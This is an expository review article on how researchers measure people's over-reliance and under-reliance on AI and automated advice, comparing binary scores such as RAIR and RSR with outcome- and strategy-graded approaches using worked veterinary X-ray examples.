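# Binary and continuous measures of over-reliance and under-reliance on automated advice

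## Advice, reliance and the two ways to get it wrong

People often make decisions with advice from a machine, such as an autopilot's course, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a language model's answer. A person over-relies on such advice by following it when they should reject it, and under-relies by rejecting it when they should follow it. Researchers in human factors, psychology and human-computer interaction have studied both errors for decades, mostly in experiments where they know the correct answers and can count how often people follow good and bad advice. Measures of reliance define "should" differently, and much of the disagreement about how to score reliance stems from this difference.

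### Misuse and disuse

The pairing goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 classified the ways people deal with automation. They called over-reliance "misuse" and said it can lead operators to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. They called neglect or underuse "disuse" and said it is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is, and an alarm for a rare fault can sound mostly when nothing is wrong. Operators then learn to ignore it.

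Both errors do damage. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in after the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The loss in the review's example of disuse is harder to notice than a grounding. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up part of the benefit.

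Language models have added new cases of over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six case citations that a model had made up. They also note the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations, sometimes because they have seen the machine err or because they overrate their own ability.

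### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention that the person may or may not act on. For example, an operator who trusts an automated controller may have no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

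The distinction between trust and reliance matters for measurement because questionnaires capture trust more readily than reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' answers about how much they trusted an AI and meant to rely on it correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), leaving more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Researchers therefore have to measure reliance by looking at the choices people make.

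### The standard experiment

Researchers usually observe those choices using the judge-advisor system, a method from older psychological research on human advisers. The "judge" receives the advice and makes the decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a profile of a person (the case), predicts one of two outcomes (the own answer) and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation and predict again (the final answer). The researcher compares the final answer with the own answer, the advice and the truth.

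The truth is sometimes a recorded fact, such as whether police re-arrested a defendant, and in other experiments a judgment by experts. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) used X-ray images of dogs that 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled independently, and counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it.

When a participant submits the same answer as the AI, the researcher cannot tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind or merely matched it, unless the participant answered alone first. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically, since someone who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of bad advice is in a different position from someone who would have got it wrong alone. Even with a first answer on record, cases where it matches the AI's reveal little, because following the advice and ignoring it lead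 to the same submission. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI.

The alternative, concurrent design shows the case and the advice together and records a single answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this workflow AI-first and the sequential one human-first. The concurrent design resembles how people use many deployed tools, but researchers can't observe whether the advice changed someone's mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found the sequential design in 20 and the concurrent design in four (some papers used both).

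Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice can change the behaviour under study. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings, assigning some to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice and the others to see it immediately. The first group agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. The second group followed the advice more but gained only marginally in accuracy, even though the AI outperformed them, because they also adopted its errors.

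Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found something closer to the reverse. They gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Participants who could attempt each puzzle before consulting ChatGPT averaged 66.7% correct, against 48.8% for those who had ChatGPT from the start and 33.0% for those with no help. The group that could answer first also asked ChatGPT for help about twice as often. But the first answer was optional, and there were only two puzzles. The advice was also always right, so the experiment could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Participants had to ask for advice, whereas the radiologists did not have to request it for each finding. Together the two studies suggest that answering first can make people keep their view or seek help, depending on the task, and that a rate of reliance measured under one design may not apply to the other.

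Guo and colleagues describe a variant in which participants first answer a whole batch of cases alone and later see the same cases again with advice. This also records each participant's unaided answer to every case, without interrupting each decision.

### Expected payoff and what a person can see

To measure the loss from a choice, a researcher needs a payoff, which is a number for how good an answer is once the truth is known. Nobody knows the truth when choosing, so the researcher uses the expected payoff, the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability.

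In an invented example, a vet and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays. In every case the vet's own answer is "fracture" and the AI's advice is "no fracture", and 20 of the 100 cases are fractures. A correct answer has a payoff of 0, treating a healthy leg −1, and missing a fracture −5. If the vet follows the advice, the expected payoff per case is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. If the vet doesn't, it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8. The vet should therefore overrule the AI even though it is right in 80% of these cases, because missing a fracture is five times as bad as treating a healthy leg.

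That calculation treats all 100 images alike. Now suppose that 80 are sharp and 20 are blurred, and that 8 of the sharp images and 12 of the blurred ones have fractures. The probability of a fracture given a blurred image, written Pr(fracture | blurred), is 12/20, or 0.6. Given a sharp image, it is 8/80, or 0.1. On a sharp image, the vet should follow the advice, because the expected payoff is −0.5 for following it and −0.9 for keeping their own answer. On a blurred image, the expected payoffs are −3 for following the advice and −0.4 for keeping their own answer, so the vet should keep their own answer.

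A conditional probability of this kind depends only on what the person can see when choosing. The blur counts because the vet can see it, but a crack found only in surgery does not. Guo and colleagues separate two beliefs that a person needs here, either of which can be wrong: how often the AI is right in general, and how likely it is to be right in this case given what the person can see.

| What the vet does in the 100 disagreements | Correct answers | Total payoff |
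|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80 | −100 |
| Always keeps the own answer | 20 | −80 |
| Follows on sharp images, keeps the own answer on blurred ones | 84 | −48 |

The AI gives more correct answers than the vet, but the vet's answers yield a higher payoff. Choosing between them by the sharpness of the image gives more correct answers and a higher payoff than always following either one.

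### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means that a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. It is the usual reason for keeping a human in the decision, apart from legal or ethical ones, but experiments have often failed to find it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected earlier studies in which advice with explanations had helped people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI scored 87.0% by itself. Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants, which gave each more opportunity to correct the other, and found complementary performance in every condition with advice.

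Averages over many experiments are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from mostly older kinds of AI and found that people with AI fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers generative AI, found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The 0.35 figure rests on the 171 comparisons, out of 1,955, that also measured the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which reports that people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

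A shortfall like the one in the hotel reviews tells us something about reliance. On a question with two possible answers, a person who scores below the AI must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But the totals do not show how much of the AI's wrong advice the person accepted, or whether better information would have let them recognize that advice as wrong. To learn that, researchers have to examine each choice and have a rule for grading it.

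### What "binary" refers to

A researcher can grade each choice to follow or reject advice as right or wrong, or measure how much the choice worsened the outcome. Which method better describes over-reliance and under-reliance?

Binary measures are so called because they grade each choice as right or wrong, though their overall results seldom look binary. In the experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one. Each trial counted as either 1 or 0, so a participant who accepted wrong advice on a near toss-up lowered the rate exactly as much as one who accepted it against strong evidence. This equal treatment is the core of Guo and colleagues' objection to such measures.

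"Binary" describes how an answer is scored, not how many answers are possible. A multiple-choice question can have a binary score, and a yes-or-no question can have a payoff in dollars. The word also doesn't describe how people behave. Lee and See warned that reliance on automation is "not a simple binary process", since an operator can hand over some functions of a system and keep others. They treated it as a matter of engaging or disengaging only to make the discussion manageable. The standard experiment makes that simplification by design, because a participant who disagrees with the advice on a two-answer question can only accept or reject it.

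## How binary reliance scores are computed

To score a trial, a researcher notes whether the person's initial answer, the advice and the person's final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Researchers label these combinations in three ways, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, the appropriateness view and the dominance view. The last column of the table gives an invented example in which a vet checks 100 X-rays for fractures, answering each one first alone and again after seeing an AI's advice.

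| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness of reliance | Technology dominance | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 58 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
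| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 9 |

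The vet's own answers are right on 70 images, the AI's advice on 80 and the vet's final answers on 77.

### Three ways to label the same trial

The traditional view scores reliance from the advice and the final answer, without the person's initial answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance, and every right final answer counts as appropriate reliance. Researchers can therefore use it in concurrent experiments, which don't record an initial answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that it cannot separate the effect of the advice from what the person would have done anyway. In nine of the vet's trials, for example, the vet misread the image, the AI gave the same wrong answer, and the vet kept it. These trials count as over-reliance even though the advice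 didn't change the vet's answer.

The traditional labels in the table also depend on the question having only two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Suppose the patient has a cold, the participant first answers influenza and the AI suggests dengue. A participant who sticks with influenza has rejected wrong advice, but the trial would count as over-reliance under the table's labels because the advice and the final answer are both wrong. With three or more possible answers, a researcher also has to record whether the final answer matches the advice.

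Schemmer and colleagues keep only the four rows in which either the person's initial answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both. They drop trials in which the initial answer, the advice and the final answer all match because these don't reveal whom the person relied on. They doubt that abandoning an answer the AI agreed with is a matter of reliance. When the initial answer and the advice are both wrong but the final answer is right, they regard this as human-AI collaboration and leave it for separate study.

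In the vet's case, this rule discards 70 of the 100 trials, including the nine in which the AI confirmed a mistake. Those confirmations may have stopped the vet from looking again, and a score computed from the remaining trials cannot measure that harm.

The dominance view keeps all eight rows. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) uses "dominance" for the influence an AI system can have on human judgment, and divides it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. In the paper, "over-reliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, "under-reliance" means leaving an answer that the person and the AI shared, and "self-reliance" means keeping one's own answer against the advice. "Beneficial" and "detrimental" record whether the final answer was right. A switch to right advice is therefore "beneficial over-reliance", although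 under the other two views it is what the person should do.

Members of the same group later linked the rows to particular biases. For instance, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) associates keeping a right answer against wrong advice with algorithm aversion. But the three recorded facts can't establish such a motive, since a vet who overrules the AI may simply have seen the fracture clearly.

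### Seven scores from 100 trials

Researchers compute each score by counting labeled trials and dividing one count by another. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates below follow the traditional labels, and *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the other five scores. The last column shows how many of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026 reported each score.

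| Score | Formula | The vet's score | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 15/20 = 75% | 13 |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 8/80 = 10% | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all trials | 87/100 = 87% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 20/30 = 67% | 7 or 8 |
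| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 18/30 = 60% | 5 |
| RAIR (relative AI reliance) | Switches to right advice ÷ trials with a wrong own answer and right advice | 14/20 = 70% | 10 |
| RSR (relative self-reliance) | Right own answers kept ÷ trials with a right own answer and wrong advice | 4/10 = 40% | 9 |

The review reports eight studies for the switch fraction in its text but lists only seven. The most common score was plain accuracy of the final answer, which 16 studies reported.

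The agreement fraction and the switch fraction describe behaviour but don't measure whether it was appropriate. The vet's 87% agreement comes mostly from 67 images on which the vet had already given the AI's answer and kept it. The switch fraction, which is the same quantity as the reliance level, leaves such images out. It shows that the vet went with the AI in two thirds of disagreements, but not whether the vet was right to do so.

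RAIR and RSR together show how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. On a two-answer question, RAIR is the rate at which a person switches to right advice, and 100% minus RSR is the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. The vet's rates are 70% and 60%, so the vet was only slightly more likely to accept right advice than wrong. Someone who switched at random would have about the same rate for both, so their RAIR and RSR would add up to about 100%. Someone who never switched would have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, so a high RSR alone is not evidence of skill.

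Accuracy after initial disagreement is the average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of trials used to compute each: (20 × 70% + 10 × 40%) / 30 = 60%. This holds only for questions with two possible answers. With more answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and such trials count towards accuracy after initial disagreement but not towards RAIR or RSR.

Schemmer and colleagues treat RAIR and RSR as degrees of appropriateness, but define appropriate reliance as a state that a person either reaches or does not. In their experiment, the test is complementary performance. The vet fails this test, with 77 right answers against the AI's 80. If the vet had kept every initial answer that matched the AI's, the number of right final answers would have been 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. With a RAIR of 70%, the vet would then have needed an RSR above 60% to beat the AI.

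The dominance view uses odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are the number of trials in which it happened divided by the number in which it did not. In Casolin and colleagues' formulas, automation bias is the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds of keeping it. For the vet this is (6/94) ÷ (4/96), or 1.53. A value above 1 means that right answers were given up for wrong advice more often than they were kept. The matching ratio for right advice, for which a low value is good, is the odds of keeping a wrong answer divided by the odds of correcting it. For the vet this is (6/94) ÷ (14/86), or 0.39.

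Campagner and colleagues call this second ratio self-anchoring bias. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians, and the ratio was 6.94 for readings of MRI scans. When those clinicians were wrong and the advice was right, they kept their answer far more often than they corrected it.

Campagner and colleagues also argue that odds ratios have better statistical properties than RAIR and RSR, which use only some of the trials and so tend to have wider margins of error. The vet's figures suggest that this advantage is limited, since RSR and the automation bias ratio both depend on the same ten trials. If the vet had given up one more right answer, RSR would have dropped from 40% to 30% and the automation bias ratio would have risen from 1.53 to 2.43.

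### One name, several denominators

Two studies that report an "over-reliance rate" may have calculated different things. The vet followed wrong advice 15 times, which is 75% of the cases with wrong advice and 15% of all trials. A researcher who counts only the wrong-advice cases in which the vet had been right gets 6 out of 10, or 60%, which is 100% minus RSR. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides right answers changed to wrong ones by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 out of 30, or 20%, although their table of the three views labels every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance.

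These figures are all correct, but they measure different probabilities. The 75% is Pr(follows | advice wrong), and the 60% is Pr(follows | advice wrong, own answer right). The 15% is the probability that the advice is wrong and the vet follows it. The 20% is the probability, given a disagreement, that the vet's own answer was right but the vet followed the advice.

*How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia, 2026) expresses the existing measures of over-reliance as probabilities, mostly for two-answer questions, and calculates all of them on one synthetic dataset to show how they relate. It also proposes companion measures for the unwanted effects of attempts to reduce over-reliance. These are useful because discouraging people from following the AI can lower every over-reliance rate while also leading people to reject more good advice.

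The review shows that published results can rarely be compared directly. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Only one reported the over-reliance rate, the under-reliance rate, RAIR and RSR together. Readers can't convert the first two scores into the last two, or the reverse, without the underlying counts.

Raees and Papangelis also conclude that researchers somewhat neglect under-reliance. The difference between how often studies measure over-reliance and under-reliance is smaller when both kinds of score are included. In the review's list, 21 of the 22 studies measured the acceptance of wrong advice, through either an over-reliance rate or RSR, and 17 measured the rejection of right advice.

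### RAIR and RSR in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues used their two scores to test whether explanations help. They had 199 people each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them many cases of wrong advice. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. Everyone answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction. For 99 of the participants, the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction.

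| | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy of own answers | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was far from significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more. Neither group reached complementary performance.

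Participants in the prediction-only group switched to right advice 29.59% of the time and to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two and mostly kept their own answers. The paper also takes this group's RSR of about 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the two rates together suggest otherwise. With highlighted words, the rates were 38.87% and 30.55%, which does suggest some ability to tell good advice from bad.

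*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a more extreme case, an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions. Mean RAIR was 10% and mean self-reliance was 86%. The dermatologists rarely accepted correct AI advice when their first answer was wrong, but they abandoned about 14% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

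He and colleagues used five of the scores in one study. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six, with advice from an AI that was right on four and wrong on two. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. The table groups participants by whether they underestimated or overestimated their score on the first batch.

| Own estimate of score | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Accuracy after disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
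|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Accurate | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Too high | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

People who underestimated themselves agreed with the AI and switched to its answers about as often as people who judged themselves accurately. But the underestimators kept far more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The agreement and switch fractions alone do not show this difference.

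He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves under-rely on AI. The switch fraction supports this, but part of the gap in the graded scores comes from how the groups were defined. People who got few questions right are more likely to have overestimated their score, so the overestimators were bound to include many people with poor final answers. The RSR figures are also rough because each batch had only two pieces of wrong advice. Each person's RSR could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone whose own answers to both questions were wrong.

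### What the scores do well

A researcher can calculate every binary score from the correct answers, the advice and the participants' answers, and others can check the result from the same records. The scores are also easy to explain, since readers can understand "followed three quarters of the wrong advice" without a theory of decision-making. Nobody has to estimate how likely the AI was to be right in each case or how serious each kind of error is, but the scores therefore rate each choice with hindsight and count serious and minor mistakes equally.

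Their other strength is that they separate over-reliance from under-reliance, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, shows why this is valuable. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, or an explanation, or both. Participants did not give an answer of their own before seeing the advice, so the researchers could not compute RAIR and RSR, and they counted every correct final answer as appropriate reliance.

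By that count, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% among those who saw everything. The separate rates suggest that people may have just followed the AI more often, whatever it advised, rather than become better at judging its advice. The under-reliance rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, while the over-reliance rate rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. The evidence for the rise is weaker, because only a quarter of the trials had wrong advice and the four groups did not differ significantly on them. Following the AI more often would still improve accuracy, because anyone who followed it every time would have scored 75%.

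## Judging a choice by its outcome or by what could be expected

RAIR, RSR and the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance all depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard outcome-graded reliance, where accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are appropriate. They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, where accepting advice is appropriate if the AI's expected performance is better than the person's own, and rejecting it is appropriate otherwise. The same choice can be appropriate by one standard and inappropriate by the other.

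| Choice | Advice turns out right | Advice turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an AI with better expected performance | Appropriate by both | Outcome: over-reliance. Strategy: appropriate |
| Follows an AI with worse expected performance | Outcome: appropriate. Strategy: over-reliance | Over-reliance by both |
| Rejects an AI with better expected performance | Under-reliance by both | Outcome: appropriate. Strategy: under-reliance |
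| Rejects an AI with worse expected performance | Outcome: under-reliance. Strategy: appropriate | Appropriate by both |

Researchers still mostly use the outcome standard. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) cite Fok and Weld in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, but write that to complement an AI, a person must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. Someone who always did this on questions with two possible answers would be right every time.

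### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts distinguished good decisions from good outcomes long before anyone applied the idea to AI advice. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". To test whether people judge decisions this way, they had twenty students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

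Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed, and 0.64 standard deviations higher even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Grading reliance by outcome builds this effect into the measure, so two vets who make the same choice on the same evidence receive different grades if only one of the animals has a fracture.

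### The objections to outcome grading

Fok and Weld first object that nobody can apply the outcome standard until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a lung specialist who uses an AI to check a scan for COVID-19. The specialist would not need the AI if he could already tell whether it was right, so the outcome standard can't guide him while he is choosing.

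But a researcher who set the questions knows the answers, and Ferrario thinks the standard remains useful for testing hypotheses in experiments. Fok and Weld also acknowledge that complementary performance, which they call the "holy grail", can be measured only after the fact. Their objection is a good reason not to blame people for bad luck, but a weaker reason for researchers to stop using outcomes in a measure.

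Their second objection is harder to answer. They describe two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that each borrower is unlikely to default, but one repays and the other defaults. A measure based on outcomes counts a loan officer who followed the advice both times as relying appropriately in the first case and over-relying in the second, even though the officer could not have told the two apart.

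Suppose 100 such applicants apply and 10 will default. An officer who always follows the advice gets 90 grades of appropriate reliance and 10 of over-reliance. If the officer tries to reduce over-reliance by rejecting 10 applicants at random, on average they turn away one who would have defaulted and nine who would have repaid. Appropriate grades fall from 90 to 82. The over-reliance rate also falls, from 100% to 90%, because the officer now follows only nine of the ten wrong predictions.

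The same problem arises with a nearly perfect AI. Fok and Weld imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, following the AI is clearly sensible, but the outcome standard counts it as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong.

Suppose that the questions have two possible answers and that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In 10 million decisions, the two would disagree about 4 million times, and the person would be right in only 60 of those. Someone who always followed the AI would make 100 mistakes in those 10 million decisions, but their over-reliance rate would still be 100%.

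### Avery and Blake

Another of Fok and Weld's examples shows that near-perfect reliance can go with very different levels of performance. Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see whether it is right. Each accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise classifies the image alone. Their expected accuracies are:

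Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance because they accept all the right advice and reject almost all the wrong advice. The exceptions are images on which they happen to make the same mistake as the AI. If mistakes are spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, this happens about 1.8 times in 10,000 images for Avery and 4.5 times for Blake. (Fok and Weld give a figure below one in a million for Avery, but their formula covers only one particular wrong class.)

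The gap in accuracy comes from the images the AI gets wrong. Avery rejects the AI's wrong answer but gives a different wrong answer on about 18% of images. Blake does this on about 45%. Under the outcome standard, these choices count as appropriate.

However, strategy grading would not separate Avery from Blake either, because both follow the source more likely to be right on every image and would receive perfect grades. The example is better evidence against using any grade of reliance as a substitute for performance. Fok and Weld similarly recommend that researchers who evaluate human-AI teams look at overall performance.

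### What information counts

Strategy grading depends on an expectation, and Fok and Weld ask, "Upon what information is that expectation computed?" They give four possible answers.

The simplest way to decide whether to follow an AI's advice is by past performance. If the AI has been right more often than the person, the person follows it every time. This policy cannot produce complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone, because someone who always follows the AI does exactly as well as the AI.

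A person can also consider the features of the case when deciding whether to rely on advice. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A system that automated the decision to override would resemble one that assigns each case to either the human or the AI.

The third possibility is to take account of what the AI recommends. A person who knows that an AI rarely reports a problem that isn't there can accept its positive findings and save their attention for the negative ones.

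Finally, the person can use the AI's explanation. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely helps unless the explanation lets the person verify the answer. For example, if an AI draws a route through a maze to show that one exists, the person can check the route much faster than they could find one. But if an AI highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the person still doesn't know whether the review is positive. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies of explanations. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with the AI also outperformed both when they had no explanations.

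Guo and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion for an ideal chooser, who makes perfect use of the case, the person's own answer and the AI's recommendation. An explanation derived from the case and the recommendation gives this chooser no new information. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's view, because real people have limited time and a drawn route saves them from having to search for one.

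Whether a choice is graded as appropriate can depend on which information the grader considers. Suppose again that a vet and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays, and that the AI is right on 72 of the 80 sharp images and 8 of the 20 blurred ones. The vet follows the AI on a blurred image. This is appropriate if the grader considers only the AI's past performance, because the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, but it is over-reliance if the grader also considers the blur, because the AI is right on only 40% of blurred images. Researchers who use strategy grading therefore have to state what information they base the grade on, and limit it to what the person could see.

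A measure based on expectations also depends on whose expectations it uses. Fok and Weld warn that strategy-graded reliance may not lead to good performance if people estimate their own relative accuracy poorly. This suggests that the person's own beliefs set the standard. If so, someone who greatly overrated themselves could repeatedly reject good advice and still be counted as relying appropriately. Guo and colleagues instead use the true probabilities, given the information the person received. Their approach is better for measurement because overconfidence is one of the errors researchers want to detect.

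### How an ideal chooser scores

Even someone who uses the available information as well as possible will sometimes follow wrong advice. A vet who follows the AI only on sharp images gives 84 right answers out of 100, the highest number possible using sharpness alone. The vet still follows 8 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejects 8 of its 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Without better information, the vet could reduce the over-reliance rate to zero only by rejecting all 100 recommendations, which would result in 20 right answers.

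Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, considers a person who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or verify it first. The best option is the one with the highest true expected utility, including the effort it takes, and regret is how much expected utility the person loses by not choosing it. Biswas's general result (Proposition 1) is that a person has zero expected regret if their beliefs match the true probabilities and they always pick the option that looks best. Their over-reliance score can still be above zero because it depends on how the AI's answers turn out.

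Biswas gives an example in which accepting the answer unchecked is the best option. The answer is correct with probability 0.8, partly correct with probability 0.1 and wrong with probability 0.1. These outcomes score 1, 0.5 and 0, and the over-reliance score for accepting an answer is the amount by which it falls short of 1. The expected over-reliance is:

0.8 × (1 − 1) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.15

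Regret is zero because the person chose the best option. The 0.15 comes entirely from answers that turned out badly.

Biswas then splits expected over-reliance into two parts. The first is the amount that would remain if everyone always chose the best option. The second comes from departures from the best option and can be positive or negative. In this example, someone who always works alone has an over-reliance score of zero, the sum of 0.15 from the first part and −0.15 from the second. If we ignore effort and suppose that working alone has an expected score of 0.6, this person's regret is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25. They have a lower over-reliance score than someone who always chooses the best option, but they make worse decisions. Biswas therefore uses regret as the main measure in a simulation of how reliance spreads through a population, and reports over-reliance alongside it.

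### The case for outcome grading

Outcomes can be observed, but working out what could be expected requires a model that someone has to defend. To grade the loan officer by strategy, a researcher has to decide which past applicants were similar enough to count and how likely they were to default. Another researcher could make different choices and reach a different grade. Estimating these probabilities from data raises other problems, and it still requires right answers. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) points out that experiments evaluating people's decisions need an identifiable ground truth.

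Baron and Hershey warn against judging decisions by their outcomes, but they describe two situations in which outcomes can also be evidence about a decision. First, the evaluator may not know what the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle crashes, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision until an inquiry shows otherwise. Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. Second, someone who faces a series of similar decisions can learn the odds from earlier results, just as someone drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck can learn how many are red.

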